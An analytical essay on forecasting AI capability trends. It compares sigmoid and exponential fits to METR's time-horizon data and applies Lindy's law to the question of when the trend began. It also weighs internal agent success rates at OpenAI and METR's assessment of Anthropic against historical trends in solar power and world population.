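The sigmoid's large advantage depends on measuring errors in minutes. If a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds when the true figure is 2 seconds, it is wrong by a factor of ten but adds only 0.09 to the sum of squared errors. A miss of just 10 percent on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR put at 173 minutes, adds about 300. The last few models therefore determine which curve fits better. A single miss of 71 minutes would add as much as the exponential's total error across all 15 models.

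METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for every model. It did not fit its exponential to minimize squared error in minutes, and Ge, Bastani and Bastani concede that this makes the comparison unfair.

A linear fit may suit someone who wants to know how many hours of work AI will handle next year, since they may care more about the latest models. A logarithmic fit gives GPT-2's second or two as much influence as GPT-5's two hours, but it is the usual choice for a quantity that grows by multiplying. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted Covid-19 cases on a logarithmic scale because a linear one would have given too much weight to later dates.

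Nguyen and Fithian give a reason specific to AI for measuring errors in logarithms. Their statistical model estimates each AI's ability from its record on every task, without converting the result into hours. Once rescaled, these estimates are almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons, so errors in logarithms are closer to errors in ability than errors in minutes are. Equal ratios between horizons still don't always represent equal gains in ability, because of the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

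The sigmoid also fits the measurements more closely than their precision justifies. METR's 95 percent interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes, and for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 81 to 411. A curve that passes within about 5 minutes of such uncertain measurements has probably fitted some of the noise. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 moved by 76 minutes, four times the exponential's typical error.

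The inflection came from the growth rate of the leading time horizon, which was about 12 minutes a month between o3 and GPT-5 and about 10 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On a linear scale, the curve had in fact stopped getting steeper, but the evidence was only a handful of models released over seven months.

### The forecast against later models

Claude Opus 4.5 had passed the implied ceiling before the paper appeared. METR published its estimate for the model on 19 December 2025. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, the forum post that announced it, gives an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The sigmoid's small average error suggests that the fit excluded this model. A curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes would miss the 289-minute estimate by 89 minutes, which would be enough to push the mean squared error above 500.

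Opus 4.5's result alone did not refute the sigmoid, because the lower end of its confidence interval was below the curve's ceiling. The result was also noisy. A reader of the announcement noted that the model had succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to 16 hours.

The next models left less room for doubt.

| Leading model | METR's estimate published | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Multiple of the 200-minute ceiling |
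|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1.8 to 20 h | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 3.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | 16 h or more | 8.5 to 55 h | at least 4.8 |
| Best models of autumn 2026 | November 2026 | about 40 h | not given | 12 |

The forecast is still too low after adjusting for METR's change of tasks. The change raised GPT-5's horizon the most, by 55 percent, and raising the forecast's ceiling by the same proportion brings it to 310 minutes, less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon. Measurement error alone doesn't explain the miss either. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) allows for a correction of at most 60 percent for mistaken task lengths, which would leave Opus 4.6 at 4.8 hours.

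The two-part model did little better. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. METR's trend line, which doubles every seven months, reaches about four hours on that date, but METR had already measured 16 hours or more in May.

The seven-month line was also far too low, and at first it was no more accurate than the sigmoid. In February 2026 it was at about two and a half hours, below the sigmoid's ceiling. It later became more accurate than the sigmoid only because it kept rising. The sigmoid's failure therefore doesn't show that growth is exponential, since a curve that bent upwards from that line would have been more accurate than both.

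### Why early data hide a ceiling

A ceiling could still be near even though one S-curve forecast failed. The early part of an S-curve reveals little about where the curve will level off, as a short calculation shows.

Let *E* be an exponential and *L* the ceiling. The logistic curve that starts out along that exponential has the value

*S* = *E* / (1 + *E*/*L*)

While *E* is small compared with *L*, the denominator is close to 1 and the two curves nearly coincide. Rearranging gives

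*S*/*E* = 1 − *S*/*L*

The percentage by which the sigmoid falls below the exponential therefore always equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. At 10 percent of its ceiling, for example, the sigmoid is 10 percent below the exponential. The table also gives the gap as a delay, which is how much later the sigmoid reaches a given level than the exponential does.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Delay if the early doubling time is 7 months | Delay if it is 3.6 months |
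|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3 days | 2 days |
| 10% | 10% | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| 25% | 25% | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| 50% | 50% | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 90% | 90% | 23 months | 12 months |

METR considers its choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. An S-curve falls that far below the exponential it first resembles only at its inflection point, when it has reached half its final height. Combining results from several models helps, but not enough to tell the two curves apart early on. If ten models each had an independent error of a factor of two, their average would still be uncertain by about 25 percent.

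An early slowdown in the growth rate would also be hard to detect. When an S-curve reaches 10 percent of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by a tenth, which would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to 146. That is within the interval of 107 to 161 days around METR's estimate of 131 days for models since 2023.

Trying to calculate the ceiling from early data gives wildly unstable answers. Suppose a quantity measures 10 at one date and 20 a year later. The next year's measurement settles where the logistic curve through all three points levels off:

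| Third measurement | Ceiling of the logistic curve |
|---|---|
| 36 | 100 |
| 38 | 200 |
| 39 | 400 |
| 40 | none |

A 5 percent error in the last number is enough to change the result from a ceiling of 200 to no ceiling, and METR's errors are many times larger than that.

The same reasoning limits what a believer in the trendline can conclude. If the best models have horizons of about 40 hours, a ceiling of 400 hours would so far have delayed them by about two weeks, which is too little to detect. A ceiling of 100 hours would stop AI short of a working month, the level METR extrapolated to in 2025, yet today's models would be less than three months behind the exponential. The straight trendline since 2019 is good evidence against a ceiling just above today's level but almost no evidence about one ten times higher.

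### The turning point of an epidemic

Epidemics are a test case whose mechanism forecasters understand much better. Castro and colleagues modelled the spread of Covid-19 in Spain, where schools closed on 11 March 2020 and a strict lockdown followed three days later. Their model lets people move in and out of confinement. The epidemic's growth rate falls as confinement takes effect, but it may settle above or below zero, depending on how strict the lockdown is and how well people keep to it. If it settles above zero, the epidemic slows but then keeps growing exponentially at a lower rate.

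Using data up to 29 March, they found that the model matched past cases well, but its 95 percent range of forecasts included both a curve that flattened and one that kept growing exponentially. Under the model, the chance that cases would peak as a result of the confinement was only 26 percent. Cases peaked around 18 April, less than three weeks later.

Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, which changed the conditions, so that result was not quite a failed forecast. But better data would not have removed the uncertainty. When Castro and colleagues fed the model artificial data with no errors or gaps, the possible paths still spread widely. They had generated those data from settings under which the epidemic escapes control, yet the fitted model gave a 3 percent chance that it was under control. Adding more days of data didn't always narrow the range. After the real peak,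 cases drifted away from the most likely forecast within about two weeks.

Two of their findings bear on the dispute about AI. First, a slowdown need not lead to a plateau, because growth may be passing from one exponential rate to another. Second, a logistic curve can't represent that possibility because its formula always levels off, so fitting one to a temporary slowdown will produce a ceiling whether or not the process has one. The comparison stops there, because Castro and colleagues found forecasts especially unstable near the threshold between controlled and uncontrolled spread, and nobody has shown that AI progress is close to such a threshold.

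### Ceilings that belong to the test

Some S-curves in AI are real but are weak evidence about ability. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a blog post from spring 2026, examines four benchmark charts that the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick had presented as exponential. All four use percentages, so no score can pass 100. On OpenAI's GDPval, the exponential drawn through the scores doubled every 237 days and implied that AI would beat or match professionals more than 100 percent of the time from about 21 April. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, scores had risen from about 12 to 94 percent, and the exponential overshot the scores of the eight latest models. The post concludes that the charts are evidence of logistic growth, which slows down.

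The forecast is right that the exponentials can't continue, but the ceiling comes from how the tests are scored. Once a model answers every question correctly, its score can't rise any further. On a harder test, scores would start low and rise again.

A logistic rise in a percentage is also an exponential rise in the odds of a right answer. A score of 12 percent means odds of 0.14 to 1, and 94 percent means nearly 16 to 1, a 115-fold rise, or almost seven doublings. If the scores followed a logistic curve, those doublings came at a steady pace. The post's best curve is therefore as consistent with steady exponential progress as with slowing progress.

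The post also suggests that better scores come partly from spending more on each answer, a suspicion that deserves more weight. On one puzzle benchmark, the leading version of GPT-5.4 cost $8.08 per attempt, while GPT-5.1 on a medium setting scored lower and cost 28 cents. Spending can't be the whole explanation, since the older model o1 cost 83 cents and was among the lowest scorers. But if much of the progress comes from higher spending, a limit on what companies can afford would slow it. This reason to expect a slowdown doesn't depend on the shape of a graph.

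### Alexander's case against calling the top

On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander grants that every exponential must eventually flatten, but he objects to people treating this as a reason to think that it is flattening now. His mock hall of fame for premature predictions of flattening puts United Nations projections of birth rates third, forecasts of solar power second, and the sigmoid of Ge, Bastani and Bastani first. The next model's result is marked far above their curve.

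These examples show that predicting when a trend will level off is difficult and that professionals have done it badly. Because Alexander chose them for having failed, they can't show how often such predictions fail. His essay also includes a trend that did flatten, the airspeed record. A fair count would require gathering forecasts before their outcomes were known, including both forecasts that a trend would end and forecasts that it would continue.

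He then asks what to expect when nobody fully understands the process. AI forecasters know how data centres work and what they cost, but not why more computing brings more ability, or how long researchers will keep finding ways round shortages of data. For a process that nobody understands at all, he proposes Lindy's law, which he explains with geysers. You would expect a geyser to erupt in the next hour if a sign said it last erupted ten minutes ago, but not if the sign said 100,000 years ago.

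The law follows from assuming that you have arrived at a random point in the life of the thing. Suppose it has lasted *a* years, and that the share of its life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It will end within another *t* years only if that share is already greater than *a*/(*a* + *t*). The chance of that is

1 − *a*/(*a* + *t*) = *t*/(*a* + *t*)

For the next hour, this gives the quiet geyser a chance of about one in 900 million and the active one a chance of 60/70, or 86 percent.

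Alexander dates the era of scaling from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. He assumes that the lifespans of trends follow a Pareto distribution, which puts the chance of this one ending within two years at 2/(7 + 2) = 2/9, or 22 percent. He admits that he doesn't know what that assumption means for AI.

He also says the trend should last another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median, meaning the trend is as likely to end before then as after. The formula has no finite mean because it gives so much weight to very long lifespans. Its 90 percent range for the time remaining runs from about four months to 133 years, so it offers very little guidance on any particular date.

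### When did the trend begin?

The 22 percent depends entirely on the choice of 2019 as the starting point, which Alexander calls somewhat arbitrary. In a follow-up, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he lists the landmark discoveries behind today's models, several of which would also serve as starting points. Only the 2019 figure below is his, and the others come from putting different dates into the same formula.

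| Start | What began then | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Multi-layer neural networks | 59 years | 3% |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning | 16 | 11% |
| 2012 | The ImageNet record of efficiency gains | 14 | 12.5% |
| 2017 | The transformer, the design behind language models | 9 | 18% |
| 2019 | The scaling era, by Alexander's dating | 7 | 22% |
| 2022 | Chatbots trained on human feedback | 4 | 33% |
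| 2024 | Reasoning models and faster growth | 2 | 50% |

This is a simple case of the reference class problem. Every row uses the same arithmetic, but the answer ranges from 3 to 50 percent depending on the age assigned to the trend. Lindy's law can't be used to choose the row, because that age is one of its inputs.

The rows also differ in which trend might end. Someone who starts in 2010 is asking whether deep learning will stop improving, while someone who starts in 2024 is asking only whether the recent pace will last. According to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. If the faster pace ended, growth could return to the slower one, which would still be rapid progress.

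Alexander writes that the median time before a mysterious trend "changes shape" should equal the time since its last change, which favours counting from the most recent one. For METR's trend, that was in 2024, so by his rule there was an even chance in May 2026 that it would change again within two years. The rule doesn't predict the direction of the next change, and the 2024 change was upwards. The rule therefore can't support a confident forecast of a plateau, or a confident date for AGI, which needs the trend to hold or steepen.

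Someone could defend an earlier start by arguing that only a fall in the growth rate should count as an end, which is a reasonable definition if the worry is about a plateau. They would still have to choose among the dates before 2024, and the chance ranges from 3 to 33 percent depending on the date.

### Objections to Lindy's law

Readers of the essay questioned whether the law applies to trends. It fits things that don't wear out, such as books, but fails badly for people, since someone aged 100 will not typically live to 200. The dispute is about whether growth in AI wears out. Some of its inputs do, as Aschenbrenner conceded about spending.

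Another objection is to the assumption that people observe a trend at a random moment. More people hear of a fad as it spreads, so someone who has just noticed one is more likely to be near its peak than its start. If public interest in AI works the same way, an observer in 2026 is probably later in the trend than the formula assumes. The objection would matter less for researchers who had watched from the beginning.

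Both objections are fair, but Alexander can answer that they rely on knowledge about AI or about fads. He recommends the law only to people who claim to have no such knowledge. If a critic knows that spending is limited, his better answer is to ask the critic to work out when the limit will take effect.

A third objection is that long exponentials are usually made of many S-curves, with each new technology taking over as the last one matures. Continued growth then depends on the next technology arriving in time, which is hard to forecast. Someone who cares only about the total can reply that it still grows exponentially as long as new technologies keep arriving. The two-part model of Ge, Bastani and Bastani levels off because it has only two S-curves. Reasoning models were a new curve that a forecaster in 2022 would have left out, and anyone who forecasts a plateau has to explain why nothing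 comparable will follow.

### What Alexander demands of doubters

Alexander ends by placing the burden of proof on people who claim that AI will never reach some particular frightening level. He asks whether they are modelling the process or treating it as a black box. If they have a model, he thinks they should be able to describe it, including how fast they expect data centres and algorithms to improve, and to say where existing attempts, such as the timelines model from AI Futures, went wrong. If they have no model, they should explain why they don't fall back on Lindy's law.

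The demand is reasonable when made of the person he describes, who says "never" and offers only the slogan about sigmoids. That slogan is compatible with a ceiling at any level, including one far above AGI. But few careful doubters say "never", and someone who thinks AGI is 15 years away can accept every figure in the table above.

A doubter who accepts the default also concedes less than Alexander implies. Even if growth has a 78 percent chance of continuing for two years, that growth might not bring AGI. And a doubter who thinks the present pace began in 2024 can accept the law and put the chance of that pace lasting two years at 50 percent.

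Supplying a model doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. Ge, Bastani and Bastani met Alexander's demand for one more fully than most doubters did. They published equations, stated their assumptions and drew a curve that could be checked against later AI models. Within weeks, the curve was badly wrong, more because they assumed that progress had only two sources than because of any lack of rigour.

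The forecast in *METR Time Horizons* is closer to what Alexander asks for. It attributes its predicted slowdown to the rising cost of reinforcement learning, so anyone can check the reasoning against what companies spend. Its author expected the slowdown and still gave a median of three years to AGI.

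## Benchmark trends compared with recorded work inside AI companies

Both sides in the dispute over S-curves treat METR's time horizon as the quantity to forecast. Most people care about it because of what it seems to imply about jobs. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the chart often suggest that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. That conclusion assumes that a model with a horizon of a working week on METR's tests could do about a week of real work.

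By November 2026, OpenAI and Google had published figures on how well AI agents do the jobs their own staff give them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published on 21 November, the futurist and novelist Naam compared those figures with the benchmarks and found a very large gap. The introduction to his earlier essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) credits him with predicting the solar and battery revolutions long before most people understood them.

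### From an index score to hours of work

Naam compares horizons at 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. For the benchmark trend, he uses horizons inferred from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). ECI has risen linearly while horizons have risen exponentially, so a fixed gain in ECI points has gone with multiplying the horizon by a fixed factor. If every five points doubled the horizon, for example, a model 15 points above one with a two-hour horizon would have an inferred horizon of 16 hours, and an error of five points in its score would change that to 8 or 32 hours.

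For the leading models on 1 September 2026, the conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the central estimate for real work at OpenAI and 177 times the estimate for Google. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. If that is right, OpenAI's agents succeed four times out of five only on research tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes.

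His main ratios are smaller, at 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, because he matches the models on both sides of the comparison. If the figures of 12 and 9 minutes also apply here, the matched benchmark horizons are a little over six hours. The larger ratios compare one company's daily work with the best model from any company, which makes the gap look about four times as wide. The scenario *AI 2027* is further off than the matched benchmarks, with ratios of 111 and 114.

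### What OpenAI recorded

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, described how the company measures its agents' success on tasks that researchers give them. An AI classifier judges whether the agents succeeded. OpenAI leaves out cases with an uncertain outcome and groups tasks by the estimated time a person would need. A second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. EconoTimes summarized its main results in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October, agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23 percent in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 percent to 35 percent.

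Those two bands allow a rough check on Naam's 12-minute figure. If we treat every task in a band as having the band's midpoint length on a log scale (2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes), only one logistic curve of the kind METR uses passes through both results for a given month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
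| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon on the fitted curve | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon on the fitted curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon of 16 minutes for October is close to Naam's 12, so his figure looks like a fair reading of OpenAI's data. It is only an eighth of the 50% horizon, whereas the 80% horizon in METR's tests is about a fifth. Success at OpenAI falls slowly as tasks get longer, so tasks have to be much shorter for the success rate to rise from 50% to 80%.

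This may be partly because the average mixes very different kinds of work. EconoTimes reports a success rate of 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Agents already meet Naam's standard on the first job, or come within a point of it. On the second they fail three times out of four, the figure Udinmwen (2026) emphasises in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. A horizon of 12 minutes describes neither job well. The 25 percent matters more for forecasting AGI in Aschenbrenner's sense, because a system that fully replaces AI engineers has to write that code too.

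### How much of the gap comes from the comparison

Nobody disputes that there is a gap. OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tests, and Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret this. Naam discusses three objections to his own interpretation in an addendum.

One objection is that ECI may be the wrong measure. Lewis points out that nobody has a proper scale for AI capability, which makes any conversion of this kind doubtful. This weakens the figure of 26.7 hours. METR's latest tests put the best models at about a working week at 50% success, and a fifth of 40 hours is 8 hours, less than a third of what the conversion gives. But the ratio of 33 changes little when METR's tests are used directly instead of ECI, since 8 hours is 40 times as long as 12 minutes. Even the six hours Todd forecast for the end of the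 year, which looks about right, would be 30 times as long.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain why the ratio rises from 33 to 133 when Naam switches to the best model available, but not the original ratio of 33, which already accounts for the quality of the model. Agents at Anthropic may still do much better at real work than their benchmark scores suggest, but Naam complains, with reason, that Anthropic hasn't published the data that would settle this.

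One objection is that some of the tasks researchers give agents may be impossible. METR's tests are meant to have solutions, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that turns out to be a hardware fault, or to get results from an idea that will never work. If a fifth of all tasks were like that, a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and a very good but imperfect one would have an 80% horizon near zero.

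OpenAI's September figures put a rough limit on how much this can explain. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so those tasks were possible even though the agents didn't finish them alone. If the same proportion held in October, when agents finished 35 percent alone, then at least 70 percent of the tasks succeeded with or without help and at most 30 percent were impossible. Taking 30 percent of the tasks out of both bands and refitting the curve raises the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 78. That is an increase of nearly a factor of five, but it still leaves a gap of about a factor of seven.

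The rest of the gap could arise because METR and OpenAI may base their times on different kinds of workers. METR times newcomers, who on some jobs took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular staff. OpenAI describes its bands only as the time "a human" would take. If its estimates assume a colleague who knows the company's systems, a task it puts at 12 minutes could take METR's newcomers between one hour and three and a half hours. Correcting for this and for the impossible tasks would be enough to close the gap, but both corrections are guesses about data that OpenAI hasn't described in enough detail.

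This supports METR's chart more than the forecasts people make from it. To replace an employee, a company needs an AI that can do a day's work of someone who already knows its systems. If a newcomer needs a week for what an insider does in a day, a model with a horizon of a week on METR's tests has a horizon of a day in that job. So METR's measurements can be right, but a reader who takes "a week" to mean a week of the company's work will badly overestimate what the model can do there.

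OpenAI's record may also overstate what the agents can do. Researchers choose what to delegate, and few will keep delegating work they expect an agent to do badly. The September report found that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. The success rates therefore cover only the delegated part of a researcher's job, and the rest is probably harder for AI.

### Does the gap grow?

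If real work lags behind the benchmarks by a constant factor, the trend still reaches AGI, but later. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which means a delay of a year and a half at METR's recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, or almost three years at the older seven-month pace. Naam's largest ratio for OpenAI, 133, would mean seven doublings, or about two years at the faster pace. Delays of this length matter a great deal for a forecast of AGI in 2027, but very little for a forecast that it is 50 years off.

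Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. If that continued, the forecasts would need a lower growth rate as well as a corrected starting point.

The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the gap. METR's recent trend would produce just over one doubling in the four months from June to October. The result also depends on the success rate used. On the curves fitted to OpenAI's two bands, the 80% horizon grew by less than a third from March to October. The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months, which is slower than METR's latest pace but faster than the seven-month doubling time METR first reported.

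If both lines are extended, OpenAI's agents would reach a working month of 167 hours in about the middle of 2029 at 50% success, but not until about 2041 at 80%. The later date is very sensitive to small changes in the data. If the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 32% in October instead of 35%, the fitted 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, and the line would reach a working month in early 2031. A worse result on the long tasks brings the date forward because it makes the curve steeper. The same change would have moved the 50% horizon by only eight minutes. Results for tasks shorter than two hours would give a much more precise estimate of the 80% horizon than these two bands can.

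The work that researchers delegate was changing at the same time. In September OpenAI reported that researchers were giving agents longer and more high-level tasks. A four-hour task in October may therefore have been messier than one in March, which would make the agents' progress look slower than it was. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but nobody needed those tasks done.

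The internal figures are good evidence that the benchmarks overstate the level of real-world ability by a large factor, at least if one takes METR's hours literally. So far, they provide little evidence about whether ability at real work is improving more slowly than benchmark scores. The rise from 23 to 46 percent in seven months is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress is confined to tests.

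### Work that a program cannot mark

Success at many of OpenAI's tasks is fairly easy to recognise, such as whether a training run crashed. Research also depends on judgement, including about which question to work on. Companies find it harder to use reinforcement learning for this kind of judgement, because success is vague or takes months to show.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues tested models' judgement by having them design AI evaluations and score philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but Newsroom America also reports that recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two results are consistent only if work can clear the bar without being useful. The bar might, for example, be a competent first draft that nobody would use.

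METR had used a set of rated conceptual arguments in its September 2026 evaluation of Opus 5.5, which was similar to the test with philosophical arguments. Ratings let researchers assess a model's opinions in a field that has no answer key, but a model that judged arguments better than the raters did would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI scaling myths", welcomed the more creative tests. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and he said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. His caution about how much two tests can establish is fair. The models did badly, but on evaluation design they improved within a year from clearly failing ("clearly below") to roughly passing ("borderline above"). Nobody can draw a trendline from these ratings, because they are not numbers and there is no way to tell how far apart they are.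 METR's Matt Putz expects trends on work like this to remain hard to establish.

Neither side has a measured trend in judgement to support its view. People who expect AGI by 2027 have to assume that judgement improves along with programming. Doubters who say that judgement lags can point to low scores but can't show that it improves slowly.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI already matters in real research comes from Anthropic, which is missing from Naam's comparison. METR's assessment of 5 November concerns only the rate at which Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks. AP (2026) reported it more broadly, as a finding that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as quickly as it was a year ago.

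Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR arrived at this estimate. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of ECI. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), or nearly two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

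That interval covers only one way of doing the analysis. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, but it doesn't choose between these explanations. The second would make Anthropic's scores a better guide to real ability than most, which is directly relevant to Naam's question.

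METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guesses that help from AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of it. If that guess is right and progress is now twice as fast as before, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one.

This guess should trouble Naam's readers most, because it concerns what AI contributes to a real project. OpenAI's September report suggests how agents that can't be trusted with more than Naam's 12 minutes of work could still speed up a leading AI company so much, if the two companies work in similar ways. By the middle of August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and people were stepping in often. A researcher can run several agents at once, discard what fails and correct what nearly works. A short horizon at 80% reliability matters much less when failed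 attempts do little harm and someone is checking the work.

It matters a great deal when nobody is checking the work, as full automation would require. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers METR's central finding significant but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to more complex work. METR's measure of progress therefore shares the weakness Naam complains of. The speed-up could be real but mostly in the skills that benchmarks reward.

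The evidence that Anthropic redacted includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR reports that the company withheld these because they could help other developers. Mowshowitz infers that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that it was still uncertain after seeing it. METR was not paid for the work, although it admits that criticising redactions could cost it access in future. The result surprised METR's own team, who by Mowshowitz's account had not expected a substantial acceleration, and this counts in favour of its judgement.

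In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, because AI is better at it than he had realised and is improving faster. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. At Anthropic, progress roughly doubled when the supply of research labour grew faster, even though the growth of computing power had not sped up. That rules out the view that progress can't speed up unless computing power grows faster, but a shortage of computing for experiments could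 still slow progress later.

In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's record of the share of its research that Claude leads, which was 26 percent in August. He projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Naam's objection to benchmarks doesn't apply to this version of the trendline argument, because it extends a record of real work.

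Narayanan gives a better reply in a comment on the same Anthropic chart, arguing that handing tasks to AI, automating them and automating the whole process are different things and that none guarantees faster progress. He points to programming, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need programmers and ship software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep the work that falls between tasks, which is hard to specify and can't be left out. METR found that progress at Anthropic did speed up, at least by the measures METR could use, which counts against his argument about speed. The chart supports him so far on the need for people, because its highest level of automation still stood at zero.

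## Trends outside AI that held and trends that broke

If extending a trendline counts as an outside view, its reference class is other trendlines, so the forecaster needs to know how often those continued. Solar power is the usual example of growth that continued after experts expected it to level off. World population, by contrast, departed from a curve that had fitted past data extremely well. Researchers have also tested trend extrapolation on large collections of data, which is better evidence than any single example.

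### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes a World Energy Outlook every year. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted its successive solar scenarios against the capacity the world added each year. Actual additions rise steeply, but each IEA scenario starts at the current year's figure and stays almost flat.

In early 2016, according to Pulse, the IEA projected solar additions of just 50 gigawatts (GW) a year, with growth levelling off in 2017 and then declining. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that in the main scenario of the agency's 2018 Outlook, yearly additions fell steadily to 90 GW by 2035. Commercial forecasters did only somewhat better. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 Wood Mackenzie expected additions to peak at 120 to 125 GW a year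 through 2024.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast of yearly additions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | early 2016 | 50 GW, then declining | about 100 GW in 2018 |
| IEA | November 2018 | falling to 90 GW by 2035 | about 135 GW within three years |
| Wood Mackenzie | 2019 | no more than 125 GW through 2024 | roughly 600 GW in 2024 |

The IEA could reply that its main scenario showed what would happen if governments kept their existing policies and renewed them when they expired, and was not a forecast. But Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* finds the scenario inconsistent even on those terms. If policy had caused the past growth, keeping the policy should have kept the growth going. The cost of a solar panel has also fallen by 20 to 25 percent with each doubling of total production. The world had about 500 GW installed at the end of 2018, so adding 100 GW a year for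 another 20 years would have meant 2.3 further doublings and panels at 50 to 60 percent of their 2018 price. Buyers would presumably have wanted more panels at that price.

A study of every Outlook from 1993 to 2022, described by pv magazine, found that the agency's forecasters had projected total energy demand fairly accurately but greatly underestimated solar. Total demand changes slowly, so a model that misses compounding growth can still predict it well.

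Solar is only a partial success for trend extrapolation, because its share of the world's energy has fallen behind the trendline. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated that if solar energy kept growing by 42.5 percent a year, its average from 1983 to 2013, it would supply 20 percent of the world's energy by 2027. They offered this as a simple extrapolation without error estimates. It implies a share of between 6 and 8 percent in 2024. Solar actually supplied roughly 3 percent of the world's energy that year, and about 7 percent of its electricity.

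Growth in solar output slowed to just under 30 percent a year, and the doubling time lengthened from two years to more than two and a half. Output doubled about four times in the decade or so after 2013, rather than the five or six times the trend implied. Extending the trend still gave a much better forecast than expecting a plateau. A similar slowdown in AI would delay reaching a forecast level by years but would not prevent it.

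### World population

In November 1960, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates. Ordinary exponential growth assumes that each person adds to the population at a constant rate *a*, so that d*N*/d*t* = *aN*. They supposed instead that *a* rises with the number of people, because people who communicate can work together and improve their living conditions. If *a* is proportional to *N*, then

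d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*²

and the solution is

*N* = 1 / (*a*₀(*t*₀ − *t*))

This is hyperbolic growth, a form of superexponential growth in which each doubling takes half the time that remains until the date *t*₀. At that date the population becomes infinite. They let the exponent vary slightly and fitted the curve to 24 estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958:

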